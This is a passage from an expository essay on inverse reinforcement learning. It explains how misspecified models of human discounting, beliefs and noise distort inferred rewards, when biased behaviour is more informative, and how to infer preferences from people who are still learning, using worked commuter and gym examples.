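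Even a tiny error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount if the observer considers every possible reward. Suppose he thinks that rewards lose 5 per cent of their value with each step. He can't distinguish her true reward from one that also gives her 950 for arriving at the café and takes away 1,000 one step later, because the two amounts cancel under his discounting. If she really discounts by 6 per cent a step, the later loss counts for only 940, and this second reward makes every visit seem worth 10 more than it is. Larger amounts produce a larger error. Such changes are called *potential shaping*, and Villin and colleagues list them among the parts of a reward that demonstrations in one environment can't reveal. A prior that favours small rewards would limit the problem.

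Errors about the environment have similar effects. Suppose a woman values the park road 3 units more than the main road, but a level crossing on the park road is closed half the time. When it is closed, the trip is 10 units worse for her. On average, the park road is then worth 2 units less to her than the main road, so she usually avoids it. An observer who doesn't know about the crossing concludes that she dislikes the park. When the city replaces the crossing with a bridge, he will keep recommending the main road. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

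Knowing exactly how a person discounts future rewards may still not be enough to infer their goals. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study non-exponential discounting, including the hyperbolic kind that leads to temptation. They show that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't learn enough about the reward of a person who discounts this way to identify the correct optimal policy.

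One of their examples, with a small addition, shows how this can happen. A woman can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1. She can then either go home or exercise at a cost of 16 and get a benefit of 30 later. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After she buys it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

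A second woman might get 1 unit of pleasure from buying a membership, lose 1 by exercising, and get no later benefit. Buying is then worth 1 to her and exercising afterwards is worth −1, just as for the first woman. If neither woman foresees her change of mind and both follow the same softmax rule, they make the same choices with the same probabilities. But if later rewards count in full, exercising is worth 14 to the first woman and −1 to the second. Even an observer who knows their discounting exactly can't tell from their choices which of them would benefit from encouragement to exercise.

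With exponential discounting, the observer judges her choice by the same value that governs it. When preferences change over time, "optimal" no longer has a single meaning, as Skalse and Abate note. The observer then has to decide whether to judge the choice by her preferences when buying, by her preferences at the gym door, or by the undiscounted total.

### When small errors in the model stay small

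*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in a human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones. It proves that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set and any assumed model, one can construct a person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state and under every reward, and who is more likely to take the observed actions than any others. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the maximum possible.

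Their example also works with departure times. Suppose a woman can leave home at any moment between eight and nine, and an observer wants to know whether she likes leaving early or late. He sees her leave once, at 8.54, and infers that she likes leaving late. But suppose that people who like leaving early are a billion times more likely than he assumes to leave within a few billionths of a second of that exact moment. They would do so only about one morning in a thousand, so the divergence is only about 0.02. Yet the departure he saw is hundreds of millions of times more probable if she likes leaving early.

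Nobody has a fixation of this kind, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it places the person's oddities exactly where the observer's data happen to fall. They then look for a condition that excludes such cases. The condition is that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, so that its curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under this condition,

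average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the divergence now covers only the true reward and the states that the person visits. If the curve bends sharply, moving away from its peak greatly reduces the fit. A model that already fits well at the true reward therefore can't have its peak far away.

For the commuter, the unknown is the scaled gap between the routes, which lies between −4 and 4, so 2/c is 113. If the true gap is 4, the softmax model predicts that she will take the better route 98.2 per cent of the time. If she actually takes it 95 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.02, and the bound limits the error in the inferred gap to about 1.5. With plenty of data, the observer infers a gap of 2.9, an error of 1.1, and still identifies the better route.

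Suppose that habit makes her take the worse route 95 per cent of the time. The divergence is then 3.6, and the bound allows an error of 20 in a quantity that can only be off by 8. The observer infers a gap of 2.9 in the wrong direction. The theorem still holds, but it limits the error only when the model is nearly right, and a softmax model is not nearly right about someone with a firm bad habit. The bound is also weaker for people who rarely err. If the gap can be anywhere from −8 to 8, 2/c rises to about 6,000.

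Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to people with wrong beliefs about the environment or an unusual discount rate, and find that the bound grows in proportion to the size of the bias. This seems to conflict with the examples of the bakery and the 950-unit loan, but Hong and colleagues assume the data would identify a single reward if the model were correct, which excludes the loan. The constants in their bound are also large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of up to 8, far more than the habitual commuter's.

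The condition can fail. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward increases, further increases never make it more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and they warn that an observer who relies on the bound without checking the condition could make terrible inferences without knowing it.

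In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the errors were much smaller than the worst case. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, overestimated the effect of the controls, gave too little weight to the future, or had not finished learning the task. In every case, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten players, then moved the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model improved.

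This is encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. The unknown reward in each was a single number, which leaves little room for ambiguity. Pooling the ten players also averages out their individual habits, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of error that a softmax observer handles worst.

### When mistakes are informative

*Human irrationality* compares observers by the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the true reward. By this measure, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than making no inference.

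For example, suppose nine commuters in ten always take the better route and one always takes the worse. An observer who keeps his initial 50 per cent belief has a loss of 0.69 for each commuter. After four mornings, an observer who uses the softmax rule with a gap of 4 has a loss of almost zero for each of the nine. For the tenth, he gives the truth a probability of 1 in 8.9 million and has a loss of 16, which raises his average to 1.6. He identifies the better route more often than the first observer, but his overconfidence about the tenth commuter outweighs this. Making no inference gives a lower average loss whenever more than about 4 per cent of commuters always take the worse route.

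As with the optimist on the grid, an observer with the correct model can learn more from an imperfect person than from a perfect one. A perfectly rational commuter always takes the better route, so her choices never show how much better it is. A softmax commuter takes the worse route on 27 per cent of mornings when the scaled gap is 1 and on 1.8 per cent when it is 4, so after a few weeks the observer can tell the two gaps apart by counting her mistakes. In a driving example from *Human irrationality*, a driver who plans far ahead stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake.

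The paper tests this in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. The observer knew exactly which bias the simulated person had and how strong it was. Every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses helped the observer at some strength, meaning that the observer inferred the reward better than from a rational person. Optimism gave the best results after 30 steps. A distorted sense of control came next, and it helped most when the person underestimated her control.

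These comparisons use the most informative strength of each bias, chosen after seeing the results. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder, and an observer can't choose how irrational a person is. But an approximate model can be good enough, since an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed random noise.

### People who are still learning

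Every prior discussed so far, apart from the model of practice, assumes that the person keeps one policy while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on imperfect people, including Laidlaw and Dragan's, makes the same assumption. The assumption fails for anyone still learning what she likes or how things work.

Suppose a commuter new to the city takes route A for 30 mornings, then tries B and takes it for the next 20. She has probably discovered that B is better. A softmax observer with a gap of 4 uses only the totals, and gives odds of e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, that A is better. The Boltzmann policy distribution with α = 1 gives much lower odds, but they are still about 2 to 1 for A. Neither uses the order of her choices, which is the best evidence in the record.

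The observer can instead assume that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her total loss, compared with always taking the best action, grows more slowly than the number of choices. Her average loss therefore approaches zero. This assumes nothing else about how she learns. The observer can guess that her most recent action is the best one and take it himself. He then repeats each of her mistakes one choice later, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss is at most one unit more than hers. In a task with several states, he copies her latest action in each state and loses at most one extra unit per state.

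This assumption gives no information about how much better the best action is than the others. If a learner takes A from the first day and never changes, she has no regret whether A is better by a full unit or the routes are equal. The paper uses this case to prove that no method that assumes only that the learner has no regret can guarantee a small average error in the inferred reward. This matters if circumstances change, because an observer who knows only that she prefers A can't judge whether she would still take it if it became five minutes longer.

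The model of practice makes a stronger assumption, that she applies the softmax rule to estimates that become accurate over time, and this restores the guarantee. If the observer knows β, he can work backwards from the frequencies of her actions. For two routes, his estimate of the difference in reward is

(1/β) × log(mornings on A / mornings on B).

If she has taken A on 90 of 100 mornings and β is 1, he estimates that A is better by 2.2 units. Her early mistakes distort the frequencies, but less so as the record grows. If her total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of mornings, neither does the bound on his total error, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. The bound on his average error is then about half as large after 400 mornings as after 100.

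The bound applies only once she has tried every action, and it becomes very weak if she takes some action only rarely. It also depends on her continuing to make mistakes. Under the softmax rule, she still sometimes chooses the worse route after she knows exactly what each route is worth, and the observer learns the size of her preference from those mistakes. The paper's two conjectures about a softmax learner, which would give similar guarantees for predicting her action probabilities, remain unproved.
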